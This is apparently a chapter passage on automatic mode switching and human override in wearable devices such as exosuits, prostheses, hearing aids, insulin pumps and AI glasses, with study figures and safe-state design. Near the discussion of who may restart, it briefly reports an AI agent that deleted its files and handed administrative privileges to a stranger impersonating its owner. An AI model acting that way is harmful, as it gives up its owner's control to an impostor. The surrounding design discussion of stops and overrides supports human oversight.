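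The same reasoning shows when the system should ask the wearer. Take the costs of 9 and 1 again, leave out K, and suppose that a question has an attention cost of 0.3 and that she always answers correctly. Asking then has the lowest expected cost for any p between 0.3 and about 0.97. The system should stay silent below that range and switch without asking above it. On a staircase, the cost of a question might exceed 0.9, and asking would then never be worthwhile.

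The formula depends on the accuracy of its probabilities and the choice of its costs. A neural network that reports a probability of 0.95 may be right only 80 percent of the time, particularly for a wearer unlike the people in its training data, so a designer has to check reported probabilities against results. The costs are judgements about the wearer's life, and a woman who has already fallen on a staircase may weigh them quite differently from the maker.

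### Fifty errors a day

A recogniser that is right 99 percent of the time still makes about 50 errors a day if it makes one decision per step and the wearer takes 5,000 steps. Shim, Nuesslein and colleagues (2026) do the same calculation in *End-to-End Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis* for people with leg amputations, who take 3,000 to 4,000 steps a day, and get 30 to 40 errors.

A common remedy is to switch only after three decisions in a row agree. If each decision has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of three errors in a row is one in a million. At 5,000 steps a day, that is about one false switch every 200 days.

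Real errors tend to come in runs, because whatever caused the first mistake is usually still there at the next step. If each wrong decision has an 80 percent chance of leading to another, as might happen on a gentle slope that resembles level ground, the 50 daily errors form about 10 runs, averaging five errors each. The probability that a run lasts at least three decisions is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the rule removes only about a third of the false switches and still lets through about six a day.

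Requiring three agreeing decisions before switching also adds delay. With one decision per step, the wearer takes two more steps in the old mode. Faster decisions shorten the wait but make the errors less independent. *RevalExo* (Lamsal, Carlon and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests recognisers on two-second stretches of movement that start a quarter of a second apart. Neighbouring stretches share seven-eighths of their data, so three agreeing decisions are much weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

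Agreement between different kinds of sensor is more informative, because they are less likely to be wrong at the same moment for the same reason. In Lamsal and colleagues' tests, motion sensors scored 83.5 out of 100 at recognising someone rising from a chair, while a system using single camera images scored 51.6. When people carried weights, the image system scored 93.2 and the motion sensors 62.8.

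### Recognising how someone is walking

Lamsal and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on how well software recognises walking modes in people who might need an exoskeleton. They recorded 27 people on an indoor course with stairs, ramps, grass, uneven ground and chairs. Seven were older adults without mobility problems, ten had had a stroke, and ten were older adults with probable sarcopenia (age-related muscle loss). The software had to identify 11 modes. The scores below are F1 scores, which fall when the software misses a mode or reports one wrongly. "Near a change" means within a quarter of a second of a switch between modes.

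| Test | Overall | Near a change |
|---|---|---|
| Motion sensors | 80.8 | 53.4 |
| Motion sensors and video | 92.8 | 68.2 |
| Motion sensors and video, predicting half a second ahead | 89.6 | 61.9 |
| Motion sensors, trained on unimpaired adults, tested after stroke | 57.7 | 35.0 |
| Motion sensors, trained on unimpaired adults, tested with probable sarcopenia | 39.9 | 22.1 |

The first three rows use data from 13 people, and each test was on someone whose data the software had not been trained on. All the tests used recordings, so no exoskeleton acted on the results.

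Scores are lowest at the moment when the device has to switch, partly because it is hard to say exactly when a change happens. When three people labelled the same recordings, their agreement on the boundaries to within a quarter of a second reached an F1 of only about 87. *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration*, a study of people with bone-anchored artificial legs, reports a similar problem. Researchers marked the changes by hand as people walked, and the error rate fell when they allowed a wider period around each mark. But uncertain labels cannot explain why scores fell sharply for people with weak muscles.

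The woman on the staircase has weak hips, so she may resemble the last group in the table more than the unimpaired one. A camera would probably help her. The best combination of video and motion sensors, trained only on unimpaired adults, scored 88.1 on six stroke survivors. But everyone walked the same course, so the software may have learned to recognise the room. The camera equipment also added 1.4 kg, and the researchers left it off 14 participants, including all ten with probable sarcopenia, because it was unsafe or too tiring for them.

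Another option is to record the wearer herself. Abbate and colleagues added ten minutes of data from their test participant before she used the exosuit on stairs. This is a small burden, but their one successful trial was with a healthy 28-year-old, and ten minutes may not be enough for someone whose gait changes from morning to evening. A recogniser can also keep learning. *An Adaptive Classification Strategy for Reliable Locomotion Mode Recognition* describes one for a powered leg that recovered its performance as the wearer's muscle signals changed between sessions.

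#### What a wrong mode does to the wearer

The harm depends on the kind of error. According to *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities*, errors during a change of mode can be especially destabilising, for example at the top of a staircase. Errors during steady walking are harder for the wearer to anticipate and more frustrating. Tucker and colleagues add that the danger depends on when in the stride the error occurs and how much it changes the mechanical work the device does. Confusing level ground with a gentle upward ramp often matters little, because both require similar help from the device.

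A late switch can also cause trouble. *Locomotion Mode Recognition with Inertial Signals for Hip Joint Exoskeleton* reports average delays of 300 to 1,000 milliseconds at changes of mode, long enough for the device to give the wrong help for part of a stride. The researchers thought a fall was fairly unlikely because their exoskeleton drives the hip only forwards and backwards and yields in other directions. But they expected the mismatch to waste the wearer's energy and increase the risk of a fall during long use.

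A device can also stop helping when it meets something unfamiliar. *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025) describes one that applies torque only while its uncertainty is low. When three new users wore it on an outdoor route, its choice of whether to help matched human labels 90.4 percent of the time excluding stairs, but only 65.5 percent around transitions. Withdrawing help is reasonable for an ankle exoskeleton on a healthy leg, but a powered prosthesis cannot do the same because the wearer is standing on it.

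### Controllers without separate modes

Designers can try to remove modes to avoid the problems caused by switching between them. The hip exoskeleton with a descent factor does this by gradually reducing its help as the wearer's steps shorten.

Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mode-Unified, Continuous, and Biomimetic Control Strategy*, apply the idea to a powered knee and ankle. They treat stairs as steep slopes, so that a step 178 mm high counts as 35 degrees. One set of equations then covers everything from stairs down, through level ground, to stairs up. At each joint, the prosthesis behaves like a spring with a damper:

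torque = −K(θ − θ_eq) − B × speed

Here K is the stiffness of the spring, θ the joint's angle, θ_eq the spring's resting angle, and B the damping. K, θ_eq and B change smoothly with the slope, so if the slope estimate is off by three degrees, the wearer gets a slightly wrong stiffness instead of the program for a different activity.

Ten people with above-knee amputations used the leg on level ground, ramps and stairs. The trials included a 13-degree ramp and 15-degree stairs, which were not in the data from healthy walkers used to build the equations. Knee measurements closely followed the predicted changes with slope (r² between 0.82 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match). The method works better between known slopes than beyond them. A model the researchers built from level walking and ramps alone failed to predict movement on stairs. The controller also still needs to know the slope, though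 this is easier to determine than the walking mode.

Shim and colleagues go further, using a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into joint torques while the foot is on the ground and joint positions while it is in the air. The only separate decision is whether the leg is carrying weight. They argue that the force sensor soon corrects an error in this decision, whereas a wrong mode can disrupt a whole stride. The network was trained on data from 18 people with above-knee amputations, but only one person with such an amputation and three people without amputations tested it in real time. The amputee walked onto the stairs without any mode change because the network responded to the lift of the thigh.

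A controller without modes still makes errors, but different ones. On ramps, the network bent the knee less than in its training examples, probably because most of its training data came from level ground. Its ankle angles closely matched those of a conventional controller when it ran on recorded data (R² of 0.97), but much less closely when it drove the leg (0.68), because small deviations altered the next sensor readings, which led to further deviations. Accuracy on recorded data is therefore weak evidence of how a leg will behave on a person.

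A gradual error may be safer than an abrupt one, but the wearer may find it harder to identify. She can tell someone that her leg "went into stair mode", but she may struggle to describe a knee that is always slightly too straight on ramps. With a gradual error, she also has no previous mode to switch back to.

### Hearing programs

Hearing devices have more time to switch. When a wearer walks into a restaurant, the new program can fade in over several seconds without putting her at risk. But the sounds around her may not reveal what she wants to hear. At a concert, one person may want to hear the music while another wants to talk to a friend.

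The decision therefore depends on two probabilities. Suppose a hearing aid estimates a 95 percent probability that it is in a restaurant, and its wearer wants the restaurant program on 80 percent of restaurant visits. If the two are independent, the probability that a switch is right is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is below a threshold of 0.9 even though the aid recognises restaurants very well.

van Stuijvenberg, Broekman and colleagues (2024), in *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, discussed this with six developers of cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve electrically. The developers thought an ideal implant would choose the program without involving the user. They also recognised that a wrong guess would hinder the user, and that suppressing the sound of an approaching car could be dangerous. One preferred to let people choose what to listen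 to, as hearing people do. Others expected preferences to depend on how much control users had over their previous devices. These are opinions and not measurements, which are scarce for automatic hearing-aid programs too.

When clinicians first activate the microphones of a cochlear implant, they usually turn off all optional sound processing so that they can set a safe range of stimulation (Baumann, Weißgerber and Hoppe, 2025, *Anpassung von Cochleaimplantatsystemen*). Automatic switching could likewise stay off until the wearer has learned each program separately. She would then have a better chance of recognising when the device chose the wrong one.

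### Routing requests in AI glasses

AI glasses switch services by routing each request to the program that should handle it. *JOVE-ICE* (Jin, Pi and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among the glasses, a phone and remote servers. The glasses recognise six fixed commands, such as "volume up". The phone compares anything else with a list of 11 commands. If nothing matches, three classifiers on the servers estimate whether the request is a device command, whether it needs a camera image, and whether it needs outside tools such as web search. A suitable sub-agent then handles the request.

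In a set of 428 real requests, more than 30 percent were device commands. The glasses and phone handled 9.6 percent of all requests almost instantly. Compared with a system that sends everything to the most capable sub-agent, Jin and colleagues' system cut the wait for the first part of an answer by about 13 percent on two sets of questions about images. Accuracy fell from 45.5 to 42.5 percent on one set and from 51.9 to 50.5 percent on the other.

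The loss came mainly from questions that did not sound visual. If someone looking at a row of plants asks why cacti have different shapes, the classifier may label the question as needing no image, and the answer then ignores the plants in view. Based on the threshold formula, the glasses could send an image even when the need for it is fairly uncertain, because a missing image can make the answer wrong, while an unnecessary one takes some time, uses some battery and reduces privacy.

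Choosing a simpler service sometimes improved the result. On spoken requests that required a tool, the score rose from 2.5 to 20.2 percent, because the more capable sub-agent tended to start needless searches. On translation, however, it fell from 82.0 to 76.7. A designer should therefore check each service separately, because one can get worse without lowering the average.

The system also has to detect when a conversation has ended, because that determines what context carries over to the next service. In the test, it closed a session after two minutes of silence, or one minute if the wearer had taken off the glasses. Stop words and device commands closed it immediately. It found 33 of 34 real breaks and wrongly split two of 165 continuing turns. Those are good results, but closing the session after a device command could cause problems. If a wearer asks about trains, sets an alarm and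 then asks "When is the next one?", the system might no longer have the context needed to interpret her question.

Jin's system begins with a request, but Alpha-Service, which Wen and colleagues built for AI glasses, can start a service without one. A small model watches the video continuously and activates a larger model when it finds a possible opportunity to help. A language model then divides the task among tools such as web search and a memory of earlier conversations. The researchers demonstrated a blackjack adviser, a museum guide and a shopping assistant. These demonstrations show that the sequence can work, but not how often it would interrupt someone needlessly on an ordinary day.

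### A hand-off from a robot to a watch

Szabó, Visuri and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Wearable Conversation Hand-off for Navigation*, tested a switch between two devices that the user could see and hear. A stationary humanoid robot on a university campus gave directions in a conversation that could then move to a smartwatch. The 24 participants, aged 26 on average, had no hearing, speech or mobility impairments. Each followed a route with the robot alone, with the watch alone and with the hand-off.

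The participant started the hand-off with a sentence such as "Can we continue on my watch?" The robot confirmed the request and displayed a watch icon. The watch then said, "Hi, I'm here. Let's continue." The researchers had considered switching when the person walked away or began talking to the watch. They chose an explicit command, and had both devices confirm their state, because they thought this would help people understand how the system worked.

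| | Robot only | Watch only | Hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred by | 0 people | 17 people | 7 people |
| Mental demand | 5.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Average time | 141 seconds | 158 seconds | 193 seconds |
| Took a wrong turn | 62.5% | 50% | 50% |

The hand-off was significantly less demanding than the robot alone, but not significantly less demanding than the watch alone. The differences in time and errors were not statistically significant, and Szabó and colleagues conclude that the hand-off does not worsen performance. That conclusion is too strong, because the hand-off took 35 seconds longer on average than the watch alone, and a real delay of that size could easily fail to reach significance in a study of 24 people.

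Participants' comments show why the transfer of state matters. Two reported that the assistant did not remember their location or destination after moving to the watch, and another found it annoying to repeat the question. Others enjoyed how the assistant seemed to jump between devices. One wanted the robot to offer the hand-off, a form of suggested switching. Szabó and colleagues recommend a shared voice and memory, and several ways to start the hand-off.

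The study did not compare the explicit command with an automatic switch, so it cannot show that the command improved understanding. It also involved only healthy people and one worn device. For the woman on the staircase, it mainly suggests that if she already wears a device that can do the whole job, switching to another one needs a good reason.

### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a system is in one mode while it is in another, so their next action has an unexpected result. Suppose the woman reaches a landing halfway down the stairs. The exosuit correctly identifies level ground and restores its full pull. She steps down again before the suit changes back, still expecting the lighter pull she had become used to.

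Words can cause the same problem. If the glasses have moved from reading a message to giving directions, "stop" might end the directions when she only wanted to silence the message. Each added device gives her more combinations of modes to remember. Szabó and colleagues did not measure mode confusion, but one of their participants believed the watch needed different commands after a hand-off, even though the assistant was the same.

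An announcement helps most when it states what will change, as in "Directions paused for your call". The cracking vent in Moore's hearing aid announced a switch by accident. An exosuit that spoke at every change of slope would be hard to tolerate, so a designer might reserve announcements for switches that alter what the wearer should do next. On stairs, a brief vibration could announce the switch and leave her hearing free, provided she had learned what it meant.

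Delay can prevent confusion in two ways. A minimum time in each mode stops a service from rapidly switching on and off, and a pause between the announcement and the switch gives the wearer time to refuse. A three-second pause would be reasonable before the glasses change from music to navigation, but useless for the exosuit, which may already be late when it detects a stair. Limiting how fast the suit's pull can change protects the wearer better.

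The system should also record the switches she rejects. Suppose a hearing aid starts out as though she had accepted its café program 19 times and rejected it once, which gives a probability of 19/20, or 0.95, that she will accept it. One more rejection lowers the estimate to 19/21, or about 0.90, and a second lowers it to 19/22, or about 0.86. With a threshold of 0.9, the aid would stop switching automatically in cafés after the second rejection and suggest the program instead. Cancelling a switch that has already begun is handled by the override.

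The device should limit how it uses that memory. Rejecting a program in a noisy café is no evidence about what she wants in a quiet one, and a preference from last winter may no longer apply. She should be able to see and erase what the device has learned. Most importantly, the device should not treat silence as acceptance, because her hands may have been full or she may not have known that it had switched.

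## Giving the wearer a working override

Suppose the woman's hearing aids switch to streaming a call and she says "stop". She might want to silence the ringing, refuse this call, hear the sounds of the platform again, or block all future calls while she is on stairs. An override is any act by which a wearer stops, cancels, corrects or replaces what an agent is doing. All four of these requests are overrides, but they need different controls.

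### What "stop" can mean

| Override | What it does | Actions it suits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Halts a task and keeps it ready to continue | Reading out messages, giving directions | Support that her body is relying on |
| Cancel before execution | Removes an action that has not begun | Messages, purchases, a planned insulin dose | Pulls that start within a fraction of a second |
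| Correct | Changes an action while it continues | Strength of a pull, volume, a grasp | Actions with the wrong purpose |
| Take over | Lets her do the job herself | Steering an extra arm, choosing a dose | Jobs she can't do or no longer practises |
| Undo | Restores the earlier state | Calendar entries, hearing programs | Sent emails, delivered insulin, a stumble |
| Lasting refusal | Forbids an action until she allows it again | Unwanted switches, data sharing | Cases that only resemble the one she refused |

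Cancelling works only if there is a delay between the decision and the action. A designer can add one, for example by holding every email for 30 seconds. A delay that long matters little for an email, but the exosuit has to move sooner.

Once an agent has passed a task to another agent, it can only request cancellation. The *cancelTask method* page on pub.dev, which documents software for exchanging tasks between agents, warns that a request may fail because the task may already have finished or may not support cancellation. In *CancelTask*, from the defence company Anduril, a task that no agent has received is cancelled immediately. Once an agent has received the task, that agent determines whether it can still cancel and must give a reason if it can't. The glasses should say "cancelled" only after the other agent has confirmed it, and "too late, the message has gone" if the message has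 already been sent.

Correcting a sent email or an insulin dose takes a second action, such as sending an apology or eating something sweet. A button that triggers this second action should not be labelled "undo", because the wearer might approve a risky action thinking she can reverse it.

A lasting refusal should be written into the mandate as a "never" rule. If the wearer cancels one call while on the stairs, her hearing aids shouldn't turn that into a ban by themselves, but they could ask her about it once she has sat down. When she says only "stop", the best guess is usually that she wants to end whatever she can feel or hear at that moment.

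### Why "off" can be unsafe

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, uses an escalator's red stop button to show that even a simple stop can go wrong in two ways. People may fail to press it when someone is in danger, or press it without cause and injure riders because the steps halt immediately. A wearer on a staircase faces the second risk from her own equipment. If her exosuit suddenly stops pulling while it is lifting her leg, her foot may land earlier than she expects. It would be much worse if a powered prosthetic knee went limp while she stood on it.

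With insulin, the harm takes longer to appear. Turning off a pump corrects low blood sugar slowly because earlier doses keep working. If the pump stays off, a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours.

The designer therefore has to choose a safe state, which is the least harmful condition for the device to enter after a stop or failure. It helps to imagine the stop happening at the worst possible moment and compare what each state would do to the wearer in the next second and over the next few hours. The safe state also can't depend on the part that may have failed, so a knee that needs battery power to stay stiff has no safe state when the battery dies.

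| Device | A bad moment to stop | Suggested safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Hip exosuit | One foot in the air on the way down | Fade the pull over about 0.2 seconds, then leave the cords slack |
| Powered prosthetic knee | While it carries her weight | Stay stiff enough to stand on until she takes her weight off it |
| Prosthetic hand | While it holds a hot drink | Keep the current grip without tightening; open on her command |
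| Hearing aids | While she crosses a road | Ordinary amplification, microphones on |
| Insulin pump | Overnight, after a sensor fault | A preset background dose and an alarm |
| Glasses | Halfway through a purchase | Start nothing new and report what has already gone through |

These are judgements, and a clinician may need to change them for a particular wearer. For instance, the hand's safe state is wrong if the hand is gripping a child's arm too tightly, so the command to open has to keep working after a stop.

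Therapy robots offer some precedents. *Passive Exercise Adaptation for Ankle Rehabilitation Based on Learning Control Framework* describes a platform with an alarm button for the patient and the doctor. Pressing it ends the exercise and moves the platform to a rest position. This precedent is limited because the researchers tested it in simulation and because a wearer, unlike a patient on the platform, may be halfway down a flight of stairs when they use the override.

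### One second is nearly two steps

Suppose the exosuit starts pulling at the wrong moment. The woman needs 0.8 seconds to notice and press a button, and the motor needs another 0.2 seconds to release the cord. At 110 steps a minute, she takes

(0.8 + 0.2) × 110 / 60 = 1.83 steps

before the pull ends.

Both times are assumptions. The 0.8 seconds lies between reaction times reported in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987). Nine men, who knew what to watch for, pressed an emergency button whenever an industrial robot arm moved past its usual turning point. They took about 0.40 seconds when the arm was slow and 0.25 seconds when it was fast, probably because a fast overshoot is easier to see. In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, people pressed a button to raise a robot and it came towards them instead. They took 0.53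 seconds on average to react, and a slow response, two standard deviations above the average, took 1.42 seconds.

| Time to notice and press | Where it comes from | Steps before the pull ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | Expected overshoot, fast arm | 0.8 |
| 0.40 s | Expected overshoot, slow arm | 1.1 |
| 0.53 s | Robot moves the wrong way, average | 1.3 |
| 0.80 s | Assumption for the staircase | 1.8 |
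| 1.42 s | Robot moves the wrong way, slow response | 3.0 |

Nobody in these experiments wore the robot. A wearer might respond faster because she can feel a wrong pull as well as see its effect, but a woman in her seventies who is listening to a phone call could easily take longer than any of these figures.

Enlarging the override button saves only a little time. Helander and colleagues estimate the time to reach a button as I × log₂(D/S + 0.5), where D is the distance to the button, S is its size, and I is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. For a 3 cm button 40 cm from the wearer's hand, that gives 0.27 to 0.45 seconds. Doubling the button's width saves about a tenth of a second at most.

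The motor's 0.2 seconds also needs to be measured on the real device. For comparison, *Emergency Stop Time & Distance*, from a manual for industrial robots, lists emergency stops of 0.44 to 0.72 seconds at full speed, though those arms are far heavier than a textile suit. *HemiBot*, which describes a rehabilitation robot, reports that the robot's software takes at most about 33 milliseconds to pass on a stop command, but its developers did not measure how long the arm then takes to stop. A maker should time the whole sequence, from the press to the slack cord. Even with an instant release, the woman would walk for 0.8 seconds, or about one and a half steps, with the wrong pull.

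She may be in trouble well before that. In pilot tests for *Effects of Assistance Delay on Joint Mechanics and Energetics* (2026), people walking on level ground in a hip exoskeleton reported discomfort when its help came more than 320 milliseconds late. This suggests that a fraction of a second of bad timing matters, though discomfort is less serious than a fall.

#### Protection that doesn't wait for a button

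The wrong pull therefore has to be weak enough for her to withstand until she can stop it. The force limit needs to be based on what she can resist when she is tired and when she is on stairs. The motor also needs to give way when her leg pushes back. If it locks, the taut cord can't lengthen and can block her leg without pulling, however low the force limit is.

Limiting how fast the pull can grow can't replace a limit on its force. If normal help has to reach 10 newton-metres in a quarter of a second, the growth limit must allow 40 newton-metres per second. A faulty command can then also reach the full 10 newton-metres in a quarter of a second, before the wearer has pressed anything. The growth limit softens the jerk, but she needs the force limit to protect her for the rest of the second.

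*ARM-01* describes a therapy robot for the arm with several such protections. Physical stops at each joint limit its movement even if the electronics fail, and a large button cuts the motors' power. The software also monitors motor current so that the robot doesn't force the arm against a muscle spasm. *Design and Development of an Upper Limb Rehabilitative Robot with Dual Functionality* adds limits on speed and torque. A hip exosuit could use most of these, but a device that carries the wearer's weight shouldn't have a button that cuts the motors' power.

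A device can also detect trouble itself. In *Physiology-informed layered sensing for intelligent human-exoskeleton interaction*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had seven healthy people walk in an ankle exoskeleton that gave them small, unexpected pushes. The participants pressed a handheld button when they felt unstable. Sensors that measured skin stretch near the ankle detected 96.4 percent of these events in people whose data was not used to train the software, mostly within 100 milliseconds of the push. If the device then took 0.2 seconds to release, the pull would end after about half a step.

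The 96.4 percent figure covers only events the sensors caught and excludes false alarms, which could unsettle someone on a staircase. Tang and colleagues also tested only level ground, and they do not report how quickly people pressed the button. Automatic detection looks promising as an addition to a force limit, but not as a replacement for one.

### One stop for several agents

A frightened wearer shouldn't have to work out which device is at fault, so she needs a single control that puts every device into its own safe state. The exosuit goes slack and the glasses start nothing new, but the hearing aids keep amplifying and the pump keeps delivering background insulin, because she still needs both. She also needs a separate stop for each device. If silencing the glasses also stopped the exosuit from helping her, she would soon put up with glasses that talk too much.

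The European Union's Machinery Regulation similarly requires that, where machines are designed to work together, a stop control can also stop related equipment whose continued operation could be dangerous. A shared stop for the woman's three devices would need an agreement between their makers.

A wireless stop can also fail without her knowing. Each device should acknowledge the signal, and the control could vibrate once if they all do and in a different pattern if any doesn't. The suit still needs its own wired control on the belt, which works even if the radio link fails.

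Perez contrasts the escalator with AI agents, where many parties share control and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. When the wearer stops the glasses, a travel sub-agent may still be buying a ticket. As with the limits in a mandate, telling the language model to stop is not enough. Perez points out that a model's output becomes an action only when another program carries it out. The glasses' stop should therefore first block access to the email and payment accounts, then send cancellation requests to the sub-agents. A purchase that has already gone through needs a refund, which the wearer must approve as a new task.

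#### Who may restart

After a stop, *HemiBot* rejects new goals until it receives an explicit command to resume, and it clears any leftover targets. This prevents an old instruction from moving the arm as soon as the stop ends. Likewise, under the Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one.

For worn devices, the wearer should normally give that command, and the coordinator should never give it for her. A physiotherapist might insist on checking the suit after a fault, but shouldn't be able to restart it remotely while the woman is on a staircase.

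More people can be allowed to stop a robot or agent than to restart it, provided they are beside the wearer and the stop leads to a safe state. A remote stop needs proof of identity. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name.

The wearer also can't count on bystanders to press the button. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts station and died ten days later. Riders had passed him for more than 20 minutes without using the marked stop button.

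#### Keeping a cancelled action cancelled

Suppose the wearer stops her glasses from buying a train ticket. Her phone's calendar agent then finds a journey without a ticket and buys one. Neither agent has malfunctioned, because she cancelled only the glasses' task.

The record of a cancellation should describe the result the wearer doesn't want, such as "no ticket for today's five o'clock train", instead of giving a task number that other agents can't interpret. Every agent that can produce that result has to check the record immediately before acting. A check at the planning stage is too early because she may cancel before the purchase.

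The record can be too broad or too narrow. If it bans all ticket purchases, she could be stranded tomorrow, but if it names only one website, an agent could buy the same ticket elsewhere. An end date helps, as does having agents ask her when they aren't sure whether the record applies.

The same method works across different kinds of device. If she reduces her insulin before a long walk, the pump could send that decision to the glasses. Otherwise the glasses might detect her blood sugar rising and advise her to take the insulin she just cut. All of this is an inference from software agents and from machines that aren't worn.

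### Choosing how she gives the command

| Input | Main advantage | What can trigger it by mistake | When it may not be available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Quick and unambiguous | A bag, a seat or a coat sleeve | Full, weak or shaky hands |
| Speech | She can name the device and the action | A phone call or a passer-by | Noise, unclear speech, embarrassment |
| Gesture | Nothing to find by touch | Reaching for a handrail | Tremor, paralysis, a hand on the rail |
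| Muscle or eye signals | Needs very little movement | Chewing, tension, glancing around | Fatigue, sweat, loose electrodes |
| Taking the device off | A clear end | Adjusting it for comfort | Halfway down a staircase |

A guard over a button reduces accidental presses but makes deliberate ones slower. For the exosuit, an exposed button that puts the suit into a gentle safe state is probably better than a guarded one that cuts the power.

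False activations matter more for inputs that software has to recognise. If a detector checks for a stop gesture once a second during a 14-hour day, it makes 50,400 checks. An error rate of one in 10,000 would still cause about five false stops a day. If the wearer needs to stop the suit once a week, that is about 35 false stops for each real one. Asking for the gesture twice would remove many of them but further delay a response that is already too slow. Recognised gestures and signals are therefore better suited to cancelling a message than to stopping a pull.

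The consequences of a stop also affect whether people use it. Helander and colleagues warn that workers may hesitate to press the button if they expect a penalty for halting the machine. A wearer could similarly hesitate if every stop required five minutes of recalibration in a crowded station.

Taking off a device can be a clear way to end a session. In *The Pen*, Tussa and Heredia (2026) tested an assistant worn behind the ear with six people, who used it while reading or working at a whiteboard. Participants consistently understood removing it as the end of the session. Putting it on was a less clear start, and one person felt that the session began only with a press. Participants were also uncomfortable speaking to it in shared spaces, partly because others could hear, which is a drawback for any override that works only by voice.

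Taking off the glasses should also stop their sub-agents. The effect of pausing them is less clear. Android Developers' *AI patterns*, a guide to designing for AI glasses, recommends letting people pause by touch, gesture or speech, and notes that the agent could keep listening afterwards. A wearer who pauses the glasses for a private conversation would reasonably expect the microphone to be off, so "pause" and "stop listening" need separate confirmations.

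#### People who can't move or speak reliably

For a wearer with paralysis, a switch beside the head or a signal from a muscle she still controls may replace the button. Researchers have used a jaw clench, for example, to cancel a kitchen robot's action. The override should not rely on the same sensor as the device it stops. A loose electrode that makes a prosthetic hand close by mistake might also block the muscle signal for "open".

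Tests of the override have to include periods when the wearer isn't trying to stop anything. *A Human-Machine Interface Based on an EOG and a Gyroscope* describes a useful procedure for an interface that uses eye signals and head movement to control a humanoid robot. A stop button flashed on the screen, and the user had five seconds to select it. Random idle periods of 10 to 20 seconds separated the trials, so the researchers could count false activations as well as successes and response times. Five seconds is a generous limit for stopping a distant robot, but a wearer on the stairs would take about nine steps in that time.

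A wearer whose movement or speech varies from day to day needs at least two kinds of input. If neither is dependable, the exosuit should apply less force, or a helper should hold a second stop control. A helper who holds this control has power over the wearer's movement, so the mandate should state when the helper may use it.

### What insulin-pump users wanted to override

*Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults* (Hjortdahl, Årsand and Joakimsen, 2026) provides rare evidence from people who live with an automated device that acts on their bodies. It reports interviews with five adults in Norway with type 1 diabetes who all used the Medtronic MiniMed 780G, a pump that adjusts background insulin according to a glucose sensor but still needs information about meals and exercise. Switching off the automatic function turns it into a standard pump, which follows a fixed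 programme and leaves the other doses to the user.

On average, the four women and one man were 41 years old, had had diabetes for 22 years and had used this kind of pump for 14 months. All exercised at least weekly. Each gave one interview of 36 to 82 minutes, answering open questions about specific events. The researchers sorted the answers into themes, one of which was the need for manual override.

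The pump's main tool for exercise is a temporary, higher glucose target, which users should set an hour or two beforehand. This is practical for a planned training session, but one participant observed that people don't plan an hour ahead when they cycle home from a visit. Several participants found the effect too weak even when they did plan ahead.

Some participants wanted more insulin than the pump allowed, for example with a meal after exercise. One was willing to sign a document accepting responsibility. Another had started a more physical job, but the pump kept dosing for their earlier, less active life. They had low blood sugar at least three or four times a day and said the automatic mode "just drove me down no matter what I did".

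Health staff advised switching to manual mode until the pump had adapted, which was difficult for someone used to the automation. Others chose manual mode for exercise because they thought they controlled their glucose better that way.

Some participants also took the pump off during exercise, and some ate without entering the food so that the pump wouldn't deliver a dose. Both methods could help during the activity but led to high blood sugar afterwards. People used these workarounds because the pump had no good option between automatic control and doing everything by hand.

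The study had only five participants, who had higher education and fairly well-controlled diabetes, so it can't show how common these problems are. People with complaints may also have been more likely to volunteer. The researchers recruited participants in 2022 and early 2023, and newer software may behave differently. The study also didn't test whether more override would improve anyone's glucose. It does make a good case for smaller overrides, such as "I am exercising now" or "allow this dose once", that leave the rest of the automation running.

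### Keeping the skill to take over

The wearer can take over only if they can still do the job themselves. Hjortdahl and colleagues did not measure loss of skill, and their participants had managed diabetes for many years before they got this pump. The difficulty they describe may have come from the extra work, or from not knowing what the pump had been doing. Someone who receives an automated pump soon after diagnosis may have developed little skill at managing diabetes manually.

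Regular practice is the obvious remedy. A pump user could spend an occasional quiet day in manual mode, with a clinician's advice, and the woman could walk on level ground with the exosuit slack. She would learn how much of her walking depends on the suit before a flat battery leaves her without its help.

Making the wearer rehearse a task that the device does better seems hard to justify if she will never need to do it herself. People accept automation partly to escape the work, and a manual day could mean worse glucose control or a higher risk of falling. Practice should therefore concentrate on what she must do when the device fails, such as getting to a seat or working out a basic insulin dose. If she can't do even that safely, the designer has to provide a backup that needs no skill from her.

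When an insulin pump hands control back to the wearer, it should also show how much insulin is still active and what it was about to deliver. Without those figures, even a skilled user can make a dangerous choice.

### When a device may refuse or delay

Some machines already overrule their operators, such as the certified flight-control systems Perez cites, which can take over from the crew. The case for similar limits on worn devices is strongest when a command would cause serious harm before the wearer could correct it. A second large insulin dose may seem reasonable while the first has yet to take effect, but the two together could be fatal. Low blood sugar can also impair the wearer's judgement. If the wearer were willing to sign a form, that would settle who takes the blame, but it wouldn't make the dose any safer.

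The wearer often has information that the device lacks, for example that she is about to cycle home or has changed jobs. Refusing an override can also push her towards something riskier, as when pump users disconnect the pump. And a device that refuses whenever its prediction differs from hers makes her choice depend on the software's approval.

It helps to separate commands to do less from commands to do more. A device should almost never refuse to stop moving someone's body. It may delay the stop just long enough to reach a safe state, up to a fixed limit. Waiting for the exosuit wearer's next foot to land could add another 0.55 seconds at 110 steps a minute, raising the budget from 1.8 steps to 2.8. A quick fade seems better for a light suit, but the delay is justified for a prosthetic knee that is carrying her weight.

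Less insulin can also be dangerous if the reduction lasts, which complicates the distinction. A pump could pause immediately when the wearer asks, sound an alarm after a set time and make it easy to resume, without restarting against her wishes.

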